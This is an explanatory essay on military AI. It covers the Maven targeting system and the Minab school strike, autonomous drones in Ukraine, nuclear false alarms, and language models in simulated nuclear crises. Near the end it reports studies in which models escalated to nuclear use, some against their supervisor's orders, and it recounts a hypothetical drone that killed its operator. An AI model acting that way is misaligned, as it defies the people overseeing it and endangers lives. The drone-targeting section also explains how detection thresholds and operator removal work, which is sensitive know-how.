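The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. The project trained computer-vision models to find vehicles, people and other objects in the footage. Users see the results on the Maven Smart System, a platform built mainly by the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a single map that combines drone video, radar, intercepted signals, documents and other data. Central Command's version had 179 data sources in 2024 and has gained many since.

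In Maven, a strike on a newly detected object begins when a model finds a possible target in a video and draws a yellow box around it on the user's screen. A person checks the label. An algorithm then proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could attack, taking account of distance, fuel and time. The user compares the options, chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result in the same program. Before Maven, according to the Pentagon's chief AI officer, people moved this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

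Maven also generates targets from existing records, by cross-referencing public information with closed sources such as the DIA's military databases (Defense One, 2026). The base at Minab was a fixed site that the Americans had known about for years, so there was no new detection for a person to confirm. When models are used to detect trucks or launchers in video, they do not establish whether sailors still use a building. A person could approve the target at every step and see only the DIA's old classification.

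Maven has used Claude, Anthropic's large language model, to summarise documents, answer analysts' questions and look for patterns in thousands of detections. An official quoted by CSIS estimated that such models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

With Maven's help, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds. CSIS says this was ten times what was possible before. By 8 April the total had passed 13,000, according to a White House figure in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, an average of about 340 a day over 38 days. The share of targets with mistaken records is unknown, but if it were one in a thousand, a list of 13,000 would contain 13 such mistakes.

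CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without making the analysis less rigorous. Its most striking evidence comes from army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. The exercises show an impressive gain in efficiency but provide little evidence about errors in the underlying records. Some of the people the software made unnecessary might have rechecked an old entry.

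### The dispute over AI's part

In the first official accounts, in March, officials told The New York Times that they thought the error was a common kind of human mistake in war. Investigators had considered whether AI models or other data programs were responsible, but the officials said new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Albergotti's sources agreed, and he argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake. Software could have compared the satellite images or found the school with a simple internet search. Reuters had found the school in Iranian business listings.

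Bloomberg published a more complicated account in September, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) lists the causes Bloomberg reported: outdated intelligence, misclassification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) adds staff cuts, but its headline overstates the case because AI was only one of several causes listed. NPR had already reported in March that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had "dramatically scaled back" the Pentagon office that Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians (Michigan Public, 2026).

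According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but the inquiry was still unpublished.

Claude's role is even less certain. The Decoder wrote that Claude, inside Maven, had suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times wrote that Claude does not directly create targets but helps officers identify points of interest. Neither account shows that Claude was involved in the entry for Minab.

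Most of these claims can be true together. If Maven recommended the site, it was probably because the DIA's database listed it as a naval facility. Palantir could then be right that the software did what its designers intended, and Bloomberg's sources could be right that people relied on it too much. The Mars Polar Lander was similarly lost even though every part met its specification. On present evidence, AI did not create the error about the school, but it may have passed the error on, and it helped set a pace that left people less time to find it.

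A mistake made in 1999 suggests that the strike could have happened without AI. During the Kosovo war, the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the bombing killed three Chinese citizens. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that databases had been poorly maintained because his staff had too much work.

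The argument that AI was partly to blame rests on the number of targets. With a tenth as many, officers would have had more time for each, and a minor naval site might have been left off the first day's list. But President Trump had made Iran's navy a high priority, so the site might have been on a shorter list too. Whether AI shares the blame depends on how high the Minab site ranked and who had looked at it, which the unpublished review may record.

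The pace was also partly a choice. Unlike a Patriot crew under attack, the United States was starting a war with a list it had compiled over many years, and most of the sites on it could not move. In Perrow's terms, commanders made the process more tightly coupled than the task required. They may have had military reasons for hitting many sites at once, such as surprise, but they could have waited for a new photograph of a naval building whose record was a decade old.

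### Whether human approval catches a machine's errors

Pentagon officials and nearly all other defenders of systems like Maven stress that people decide on every strike. The protection this gives depends on whether those people are able and willing to reject the system's recommendations. Weapons that don't need human approval for each strike raise different problems.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports the largest experiment on this question in a military setting. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, in samples meant to represent each population. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received advice, described as coming from either a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answers. The researchers also varied how competent and well tested they said the adviser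 was.

People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overrate what they know. The results also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's confidence in themselves and how the adviser was described.

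This is useful for training, because it suggests that a short introduction to an AI system could make its users more credulous. It is weaker evidence about targeting officers, because the participants were members of the public, nobody's life depended on their answers, and no commander was waiting for a target list. Changing an answer to agree with an adviser is also sensible when the adviser is usually right. Hawley's observations of Patriot crews who trusted their systems too much provide some of the missing evidence, since those crews were soldiers with real weapons.

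The experiment was not designed to test a problem that the Minab strike exposed. Its participants could look at the aircraft themselves, so they had some evidence besides the advice. An officer who approves a target using the same database that produced the recommendation has no second source. One wrong entry then causes both the software and the officer to make the same mistake, which is known as a common-cause failure. Even an officer with no automation bias would approve the school unless something prompted a look at newer images.

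### Maven in Syria and Somalia

Some evidence has emerged about Maven's record before the war with Iran. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation that Airwars published with The Intercept in November, begins with the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Most American surveillance was focused on Baghdadi's compound. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, said that he and two friends were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Both friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The American military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

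If Barakat's account is correct, the model detected a real vehicle, but it could not show who was inside or why they were driving there. The detection gave the commander another object to judge in the middle of a raid, while the cameras were pointed elsewhere. In Minab, by contrast, the Americans had years of images, but nobody brought the right ones to the person deciding.

Shabibi also examined Somalia, where the United States had fought a covert campaign for over a decade before Maven was introduced at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Maven's models had been trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, described Somalia as "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars. Shabibi found that civilian harm increased after Maven's introduction, and found no evidence for its advocates' claim that it made targeting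 more accurate or reduced harm.

The second finding is a fair criticism of those advocates, who ought to have evidence. But the increase does not show that Maven caused the additional harm. President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, and the campaign intensified. More strikes can kill more civilians even if each one becomes more accurate. For example, if strikes doubled and the harm per strike fell by a third, total harm would still rise by a third.

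A researcher trying to separate AI's effect from other factors would need to know which strikes used Maven and compare them with similar strikes that did not. That information is classified, and some of it may not exist. In 2024 a senior American official boasted that AI had helped to identify targets for strikes in Iraq, but Central Command later said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. A military that does not record when it uses a tool cannot itself find out whether the tool makes its strikes safer.

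### Which remedies would have stopped the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system after Minab, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which retells a Bloomberg report from September. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Planners use more public information about civilian life around a site and have stricter procedures for refreshing old targets before a strike. But Maven still cannot correct the authoritative database, so a wrong entry can remain there after someone notices the error.

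Linking the databases would address the earliest failure. If the analyst's 2019 remark had appeared beside the entry for Minab, everyone who later opened the entry could have seen that a colleague thought the site was a school. But they might not have acted on it. Reviewers returned to the site several times without changing its classification, and a database that collects every analyst's doubts may hold too many for planners to read in a hurry. The remark would also have had to change the target's status, at least until someone resolved it.

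Automatic checks of targets against public maps look promising. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts have suggested comparing each target with services such as Google Maps and having a person review any conflict. This would probably have flagged the school in Minab, given the business listing and the school's long presence online. The check would take little effort to run on thousands of targets, and human reviewers are weakest at that volume. It would miss schools and clinics that no public map records, which are likely to be common in poor or closed countries, and an enemy could register a barracks as a school. A flag should therefore lead to an investigation rather than settle whether the site is civilian.

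The targeting platform had already warned that its intelligence was out of date, and commanders reportedly carried on. Expiry dates would be stronger than warnings if the software kept expired targets off strike lists until someone had checked them against recent images. Such a block would very probably have saved the school, because by December 2025 the images showed people apparently playing in the yard. Someone checking them would not have needed to remember the note from 2019 or already suspect anything about the building. The checks would have meant a shorter list on the first day or a later start. Commanders would also want a way to override the block in an emergency. Overrides would have to be rare and traceable to a named officer, or the block would become as easy to ignore as the warnings were.

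Vetting, a separate check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, is still optional under American doctrine. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it for the Iranian targets. Making it compulsory would help only if the people doing it had new images and enough time. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, said that he could hardly find people for targeting jobs even in 2017, after two decades of military focus on counterterrorism. If a few specialists had to vet a thousand targets in a day, they could do little more than sign the approvals. Restoring the civilian-protection staff might provide some of the people needed, though nobody has shown that the office would have examined this site.

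The slow inquiry is itself a safety problem, because the United States kept using the same databases to strike Iran. The first two stages of the usual damage assessment were complete within a week and indicated that an American strike had hit the school. According to Cohen's sources, Central Command did not order the third stage, in which analysts normally examine all the relevant intelligence, and it restricted the interviews from the separate investigation to a handful of officers. An official replied that the investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the failures went back so many years that they needed more study. Investigators submitted their report in April. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers were holding it back until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the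 Midterms* (2026).

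## Attack drones that choose targets without an operator

People approved the strike on the school in Minab using incorrect records. With an autonomous weapon, people decide before launch where to send it and what it should look for, but nobody approves the particular object it hits. The scene may also have changed by the time the weapon arrives.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On the afternoon of 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone exploded beside a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, whom the Russian investigative outlet The Insider names as Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Pryamyi's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station* reports that the regional governor initially counted two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy.

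The drone was a Molniya, a cheap foam and plywood aircraft that a pilot normally steers by radio, but this one apparently had no pilot. Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that operators had programmed it to fly to the gas station, where the software was to select the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building, hit a wall and exploded before reaching its target.

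The deaths and the place of the explosion are well established. Nvidia confirmed that the newspaper's photographs showed its Jetson Orin, a computer that costs a few hundred dollars and can run image recognition on a drone. But those photographs show parts of two other drones, which had failed to explode. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed three people. Most of what is known about that drone comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who had the debris but whose country is a party to the war.

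They inferred that it was autonomous partly because it carried a camera but no antenna, and flew in a group of about six drones, none of which transmitted radio signals. This is good evidence that nobody was steering it by radio, but not that its software selected a target, because a drone can also use a camera to fly to a fixed point without recognising anything there. The strongest clue is the code on the unencrypted computer, which the officials said showed what kinds of objects the drone had learned to attack. Reporters saw the hardware but relied on the officials' description of the code.

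Russia aimed the drone at a civilian gas station, so the attack was deliberate, and an explosion among the propane tanks would probably have killed people too. But UNIDIR's definition counts harm in an unintended place as an accident, and presumably nobody chose the wall as a target. Either way, a more careful army could send a similar drone against an ammunition truck and kill people in the next street in the same way. The fault also seems to have been in the steering, which means a drone could kill someone on the way even if it identified its target correctly.

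Two other reports of attacks without an operator are based on weaker evidence. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that in May 2025 seven Russian V2U drones left their planned mission after detecting a cluster of vehicles and civilians, circled and attacked. If nobody ordered the change, this was a more worrying failure than the one in Zaporizhzhia, because the software replaced the planned target with another. But the V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 still had modems for the mobile phone network, and only those it recovered that autumn lacked them. An operator may therefore have redirected the group over that network.

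In the other report, the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy says that around mid-2024 ten Ukrainian drones cut their own radio links near the Ukrainian town of Chasiv Yar, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed this, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026).

### How the drone finds its target

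Before launch, the operators load a route, photographs of the terrain and a trained image detector onto the drone. In flight, its computer compares the camera's view with the photographs to stay on course without satellite navigation. Ukrainian military intelligence found this method in the V2U, a Russian strike drone, according to Kohanets's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*. American Tomahawk cruise missiles did something similar in the 1980s. The control unit of a Russian cruise missile that navigates this way weighs about 20 kilograms, but a computer the size of a credit card is now enough, according to the Ukrainian Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*.

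The drone starts using its detector near the target. In NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026), Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, says the Russian drones usually use YOLOv5, a freely available neural network. Engineers train such a network on thousands of pictures in which people have marked the objects to find. The network then draws boxes around parts of each camera image and gives each box a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The program discards every box that scores below a threshold set by the engineers. If several boxes remain, another rule ranks them and picks one. Terminal guidance then corrects the drone's course to keep that object in the middle of the picture until the drone hits it. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), Beskrestnov says the drone is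 in effect ordered to fly in a given direction and attack the first warehouse it detects.

The threshold determines which mistakes are most common. Suppose that over many flights the cameras pass 100 propane tanks and 1,000 objects that resemble them, such as water tanks and boilers. With invented detection rates, the results might be:

| Threshold | Propane tanks accepted | Propane tanks missed | Look-alikes accepted | Share of accepted targets that are wrong |
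|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 80 | 47% |
| 0.3 | 97 | 3 | 200 | 67% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 adds 30 propane tanks and 70 look-alikes to the targets. False targets increase faster because look-alikes are ten times as common as propane tanks, just as friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered missiles over Iraq.

An attacker who cares little about bystanders has a reason to set the threshold low. A one-way drone is lost even if it finds no target, so its owner loses nothing more by letting it attack a doubtful object, while people nearby bear the risk. Molfar Intelligence Institute argues that even if the algorithms were wrong 25 per cent of the time, the number of drones would make up for the errors. CSIS cites reports of about 2,200 launches of one Molniya model in September 2025. If all of those drones had been autonomous and a quarter had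 selected the wrong object, there would have been about 550 wrong selections that month.

Raising the threshold does not prevent every mistake, because the score measures how closely an object matches the training pictures. A water tank that looks like a propane tank from every side may score 0.95. Scores also become unreliable in snow, smoke or unfamiliar light. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the Zaporizhzhia drone had learned in virtual reality to track objects. A simulated street may lack much of the clutter of a real one.

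In June 2025, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from the Institute for the Study of War, noted that drones with machine-learning models still needed people to identify targets or retrain the models for new conditions. Software can now identify targets, but people are still needed for the retraining. The Russian manufacturer Kronshtadt has developed a system for retraining detectors with pictures from the user's own aircraft. A one-way drone without a radio sends no pictures back, so its makers may never find out what it mistook for a target.

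A network trained only to find tanks may also fail to detect a wall in front of them or people refuelling cars beside them. If the drone has no receiver, nobody can call it back. By contrast, a remote pilot who sees a bus pull in can turn away, and a Patriot operator can abort a missile in flight.

Such attacks may also leave investigators few operator logs or video recordings, Small Wars Journal warns. One autonomous Molniya that Ukraine shot down even had a circuit meant to blow it up when someone opened the cover, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026).

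### Why armies give up the radio link

Jammers, which drown out the pilot's radio signal with noise, are cheap compared with interceptors and have been one of Ukraine's main defences against drones. Radio transmissions also help defenders detect a drone, and its pilot has become a prime target. The autonomous Molniya has no radio link to jam, so Ukraine has to shoot it down. With autonomous navigation, one or two drones can often do what used to take eight or nine, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*.

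Armies first responded to jamming by automating only the end of the flight. A pilot picks the target, and the software keeps the drone on it if the signal fails. All mass-produced Molniya drones have this function, which follows a moving patch of contrast without identifying what it is. It doesn't help if longer-range jamming breaks the link before the pilot can see the target. More advanced drones, with computers such as the Jetson Orin, can detect and classify possible targets, so the operator only has to confirm the attack. Molfar Intelligence Institute says that removing this confirmation requires no new hardware or software. On such drones, an army keeps a person in charge of the choice as a matter of policy, which it can change during a war.

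A drone controlled through optical fibre resists jamming and keeps its pilot, who can break off the attack until the last moment. The drone unwinds a thin cable that carries the picture and the commands, and Russia is already testing a Molniya that works this way. The cable adds weight and reduces the payload and flight time, so it will not suit every mission. Jamming gives armies a strong reason to give up radio, but the fibre option weakens the case for removing the operator as well.

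### Faults that testing catches

A YFQ-42, an uncrewed prototype that General Atomics is developing to fly alongside American fighters, crashed in April 2026. In Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the company's president, David Alexander, blamed a newly designed autopilot. US Navy drone boats also had accidents during tests in 2025. Reuters reported that one stalled off California and another ran into it. In a separate test, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water.

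Developers run tests to find such faults before a weapon enters service. A detector's mistakes can stay hidden through hundreds of successful flights, while faults in steering or propulsion are relatively easy to notice because the vehicle crashes or stops. Testers won't learn that a detector confuses water tanks with propane tanks unless the test range has a water tank. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing its autonomous drones on Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, which exposes the city's residents to dangers that a test range is supposed to contain.

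The best-known story of a failed drone test comes from an American colonel, who in 2023 appeared to describe a simulation in which a drone killed its operator for keeping it from its targets. The air force said that it had run no such simulation and called the scenario a "hypothetical thought experiment" (Demarest, 2023, *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*), so the story is not evidence of a real failure. The worry is still reasonable, because software can pursue a badly specified goal in harmful ways, like the imaginary power company's program that wrecked its turbines. But the known failures are more ordinary, such as a drone flying into a wall.

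### Limits that people can build in

A Swedish test in January 2026 shows how people can restrict an autonomous weapon in advance. A small BAE Systems drone flew over a snowy range, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. The drone's software, from the Swedish company Scaleout, ran on a Jetson Orin Nano and needed no outside communication, according to *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (Downing, 2026). *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that the testers kept a connection open and a pilot on standby, but did not need the pilot. People had also set the mission's limits and drawn the map the drone relied on, according to *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026). One successful strike gives little indication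 of how often the system would choose the wrong target.

Scaleout describes separate modules for detecting objects, estimating their positions, ranking targets and steering. Engineers can put a geographic limit between ranking and steering, so that the drone steers towards a target only if the target's estimated position is inside the permitted area.

Such a limit depends on the drone's estimate of its own position. If the estimate is off by 200 metres, the whole permitted area shifts by 200 metres, much as the Patriot's clock error shifted its range gate. Jamming of satellite navigation makes such errors more likely, and armies most want autonomous drones where jamming is common, so the boundary may be least accurate there. Planners can allow for this by making the permitted area smaller. They also need current information about what is inside it. An officer who relied on the old American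 records would have marked the school in Minab as part of the naval base.

Armies can also restrict the kinds of target a drone can attack. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, finds and attacks radar transmitters without an operator. Few civilian objects emit a signal like an air defence radar's, whereas propane tanks stand beside homes and shops.

A time limit on the search guards against changes after launch. A planner may know that a road is free of civilian traffic at dawn but not at nine o'clock, so the drone should stop searching before then. The limit needs only an onboard clock, so jamming can't disable it. But when the time runs out, the drone is still in the air with an explosive on board. Some of Russia's autonomous drones have come down without exploding, which can leave a live charge for someone to find. The drone therefore also needs a way to neutralise itself, for example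 by disarming its fuse and landing on empty ground. A Swedish purchase described in *Sweden buys recce-strike vehicles, coupled by common software* (Hill, 2026) includes a strike drone that, according to Army Technology, has three-stage safety mechanisms and can destroy itself on a remote command. Jamming may block that command, so a drone meant to fly without a link needs an automatic version.

These limits could not have made Zaporizhzhia safe, because the operators had chosen a gas station in a city. A fuse that armed only after the drone locked on to a permitted target might have prevented the explosion at the wall, if the drone hit the wall before locking on.

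Some experts argue that future weapons should be required to carry AI, because an artillery shell or unguided bomb cannot detect what it is about to hit. The International Red Cross and human rights groups object that machines would then be interpreting the laws of war. The experts' argument is convincing only if designers use the drone's camera to call off attacks, for instance by training the detector to recognise people and making the drone turn away when any are close. A drone that can detect only propane tanks does not protect bystanders in this way. One that turns away from people could be safer than artillery, though not necessarily safer than a drone with a pilot and a working video link.

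## False warnings of nuclear attack and AI advice in a crisis

When a Patriot battery mistakes a friendly jet for a missile, the harm is usually limited to that aircraft, but a false warning of nuclear attack could prompt a response that kills millions of people. American and Soviet warning systems gave several serious false alarms between 1979 and 1983, and each time people recognised the error before anyone launched a missile. None of those systems used machine learning, but the false alarms are relevant to AI because strategists have begun to consult language models, whose advice could influence how people judge the next alarm.

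### The alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the American and Canadian headquarters that watches for missiles, showed a large Soviet attack. Missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. The president's emergency command plane took off without him.

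A missile fired from the Soviet Union would have taken about half an hour to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast much less. After six minutes, leaders decided against retaliating because satellite data had not confirmed any launch. Radar showed no attack either. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that the satellites could detect Soviet launches almost anywhere on Earth, and that radars could detect missiles approaching the United States.

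The usual explanation for the false alarm is that a technician had loaded a training tape of a simulated attack into a working NORAD computer. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* instead attributes it to routine testing of an overworked system. UPI (2019) reports that NORAD's commander later said nobody could replicate the exact failure. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says officers had some doubts from the beginning because relations with Moscow were fairly calm.

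In June 1980 the fault was a computer chip that cost 47 cents. NORAD constantly sent the other command centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, partly to check that the circuits worked. The chip inserted the digit 2 into this message at random. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the night of 3 June from declassified documents, which disagree on some details:

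| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | A screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, shows two submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 2:27 | Its duty officer orders bomber crews to start their engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:29 | The bomber crews receive a new order, probably to shut down their engines |
| 2:31 | The screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
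| 2:37 | A Pentagon screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 2:49 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls senior commanders into a conference |
| 2:51 | An airborne command post takes off in the Pacific |
| 2:58 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

Officers at both centres had a second display that took data directly from satellites and some of the radars, and it showed no attack. Before the 2:49 conference, staff at every command post were reportedly convinced that the numbers were wrong, yet the procedures continued and a plane took off. Three days later, while engineers were trying to reproduce the fault, the false numbers returned. Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their bombers again and kept them on alert for 13 minutes after the Pentagon's conference had ended.

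A phone call about one of these alarms woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. He was about to telephone Carter when he learned of the error, according to the National Security Archive, which dates the call to November 1979. Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980.

The Soviet false alarm came at a much worse time. On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. On the night of 26 September, a new satellite warning system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, had only minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He told them it was a false alarm. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

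Ground radars eventually confirmed that no missiles were coming, but they could not detect anything beyond the horizon, so Petrov had to judge the warning without them. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellite system. Petrov did not control any weapons, and his superiors might also have waited for the radars, so nobody can say that he alone prevented a war. But he used knowledge about how wars start that the satellites' software did not contain.

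### Why an alarm is probably false

Suppose a warning system detects every attack but gives one false alarm a year, and a real attack is expected once in 1,000 years. Over 1,000 years, the system would give 1,000 false alarms and one true one, so only about one alarm in 1,001 would be real.

One false alarm a year is realistic for that period. NORAD told Senate investigators that its computers or communications equipment sent out false information two or three times a year. Officers also held between 1,500 and 2,000 low-level conferences a year about real physical signals, and judged fewer than 100 of those signals a possible threat to North America.

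If a machine launched missiles at every alarm, its first launch would almost certainly be a mistake, and it would probably come soon. If false alarms occurred at random once a year on average, there would be a 63 per cent chance of at least one in the first year.

Even with better sensors, most alarms could still be false. If real attacks came once in 1,000 years on average and the system gave only one false alarm a century, only one alarm in 11 would be real. Even odds that an alarm was real would require no more than one false alarm in 1,000 years, and nobody can test a warning system for long enough to establish that.

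A second, independent sensor is more practical. If radar wrongly confirmed one in 1,000 false satellite alarms, about one false alarm would pass both checks in 1,000 years, alongside the one real attack. That also gives even odds that an alarm is real, which is much better but still far too uncertain to justify launching automatically. The calculation assumes that the two sensors fail for different reasons. An AI model that merged their data into a single threat score would bring back the risk of a common-cause failure.

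The estimate of one attack in 1,000 years is a guess, and it would change in a crisis. If the chance of an attack this week were 1 per cent, and false alarms still came once a year, an alarm would be real about one time in three. Officers would have much more reason to believe an alarm, even though the sensors were no more accurate. A false alarm is therefore most dangerous when both sides are preparing to fight.

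Supporters of a fast response worry that an attack could destroy land-based missiles before anyone gave the order to use them. This is a real problem for a country that depends on such missiles. Countries with nuclear-armed submarines hidden at sea can wait, because the submarines would probably survive.

### How an accident could become a war

AI could make false alarms more dangerous even if nobody connects it to nuclear weapons. Faster analysis could give leaders more time to think, but it could also lead them to act sooner. If each side expects the other to act sooner, both have a reason to hurry.

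The two sides' systems could also react to each other. Suppose a false alarm leads one country to move its bombers, and the other country's software classifies the movement as preparation for an attack and recommends moving missiles in response. The first country's software then treats the missile movement as confirmation of the original alarm. Trading programs have escalated one another's reactions in a similar way within minutes. In June 1980, the bomber engines ran only briefly, and there was no automated Soviet system that responded within seconds.

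Arnold and Toner imagine an American missile defence system called Global Eye, which can launch interceptors without human approval. Unusual weather over the Bering Strait produces a glare on the horizon. The software misclassifies the glare as a series of missile launches and fires interceptors. Chinese radar detects them as they climb, and commanders who believe they are under attack order a retaliatory strike.

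The glare resembles the sunlight that fooled the Soviet satellites in 1983. But the missiles on the Chinese screens are real, so checking a second sensor, which exposed the earlier errors, would confirm the missiles and make this error more convincing. The Chinese commanders would have to work out the purpose of the launch. Similarly, in January 1995, Russian radar detected a scientific rocket launched from Norway. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews, and the alert went as far as President Yeltsin.

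American officials would have minutes to persuade Beijing that the launch was an accident, and they might not know why it had happened. Without an explanation, Beijing would find it hard to tell an accident from a deliberate launch that Washington was denying. In 1980, the cause of NORAD's false warning was a faulty chip, and engineers were still trying to reproduce the error three days later. A learned model may have no broken part to find, so its developers could need much longer to explain one wrong classification.

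This accident is easiest to stop before the interceptors launch. If Global Eye needed radar confirmation as well as a camera image, the glare alone could not trigger a launch. Waiting for radar would add some delay, and Arnold and Toner point out that seconds can decide whether an interceptor hits. That delay seems acceptable for a country that is not already at war.

### Language models in simulated crises

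Strategists already use chatbots for advice, Kenneth Payne of King's College London said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), though "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos." Researchers have tried to find out what advice chatbots would give.

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play the leaders of invented countries. All five escalated at first, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and nuclear attacks were rare, but some escalations were sudden and hard to predict. These models are now several generations old. A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer ones and found that some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders,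 and that better reasoning did not eliminate the problem.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, with 329 turns in all. Each model led one of two nuclear powers loosely inspired by the Cold War. On every turn it assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's action before choosing its own.

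At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. Threats of strategic strikes, the kind that destroy cities, occurred in 76 per cent. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides when it faced a copy of itself:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
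| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, and it lost all of those games it played against the other models. But it used nuclear weapons every time it faced defeat by a fixed turn. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes a similar pattern in other simulations, where nuclear weapons tended to be used when a side was about to lose a conventional war.

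No model in Payne's games chose any of the eight available concessions. After one side took a nuclear step, which could be as little as an alert, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. The outcome depended heavily on which models were playing. Claude against itself reached nuclear use on the fourth turn, while GPT-5.2 against itself played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Governments that rely on advice from such models may not know which model their opponent is using.

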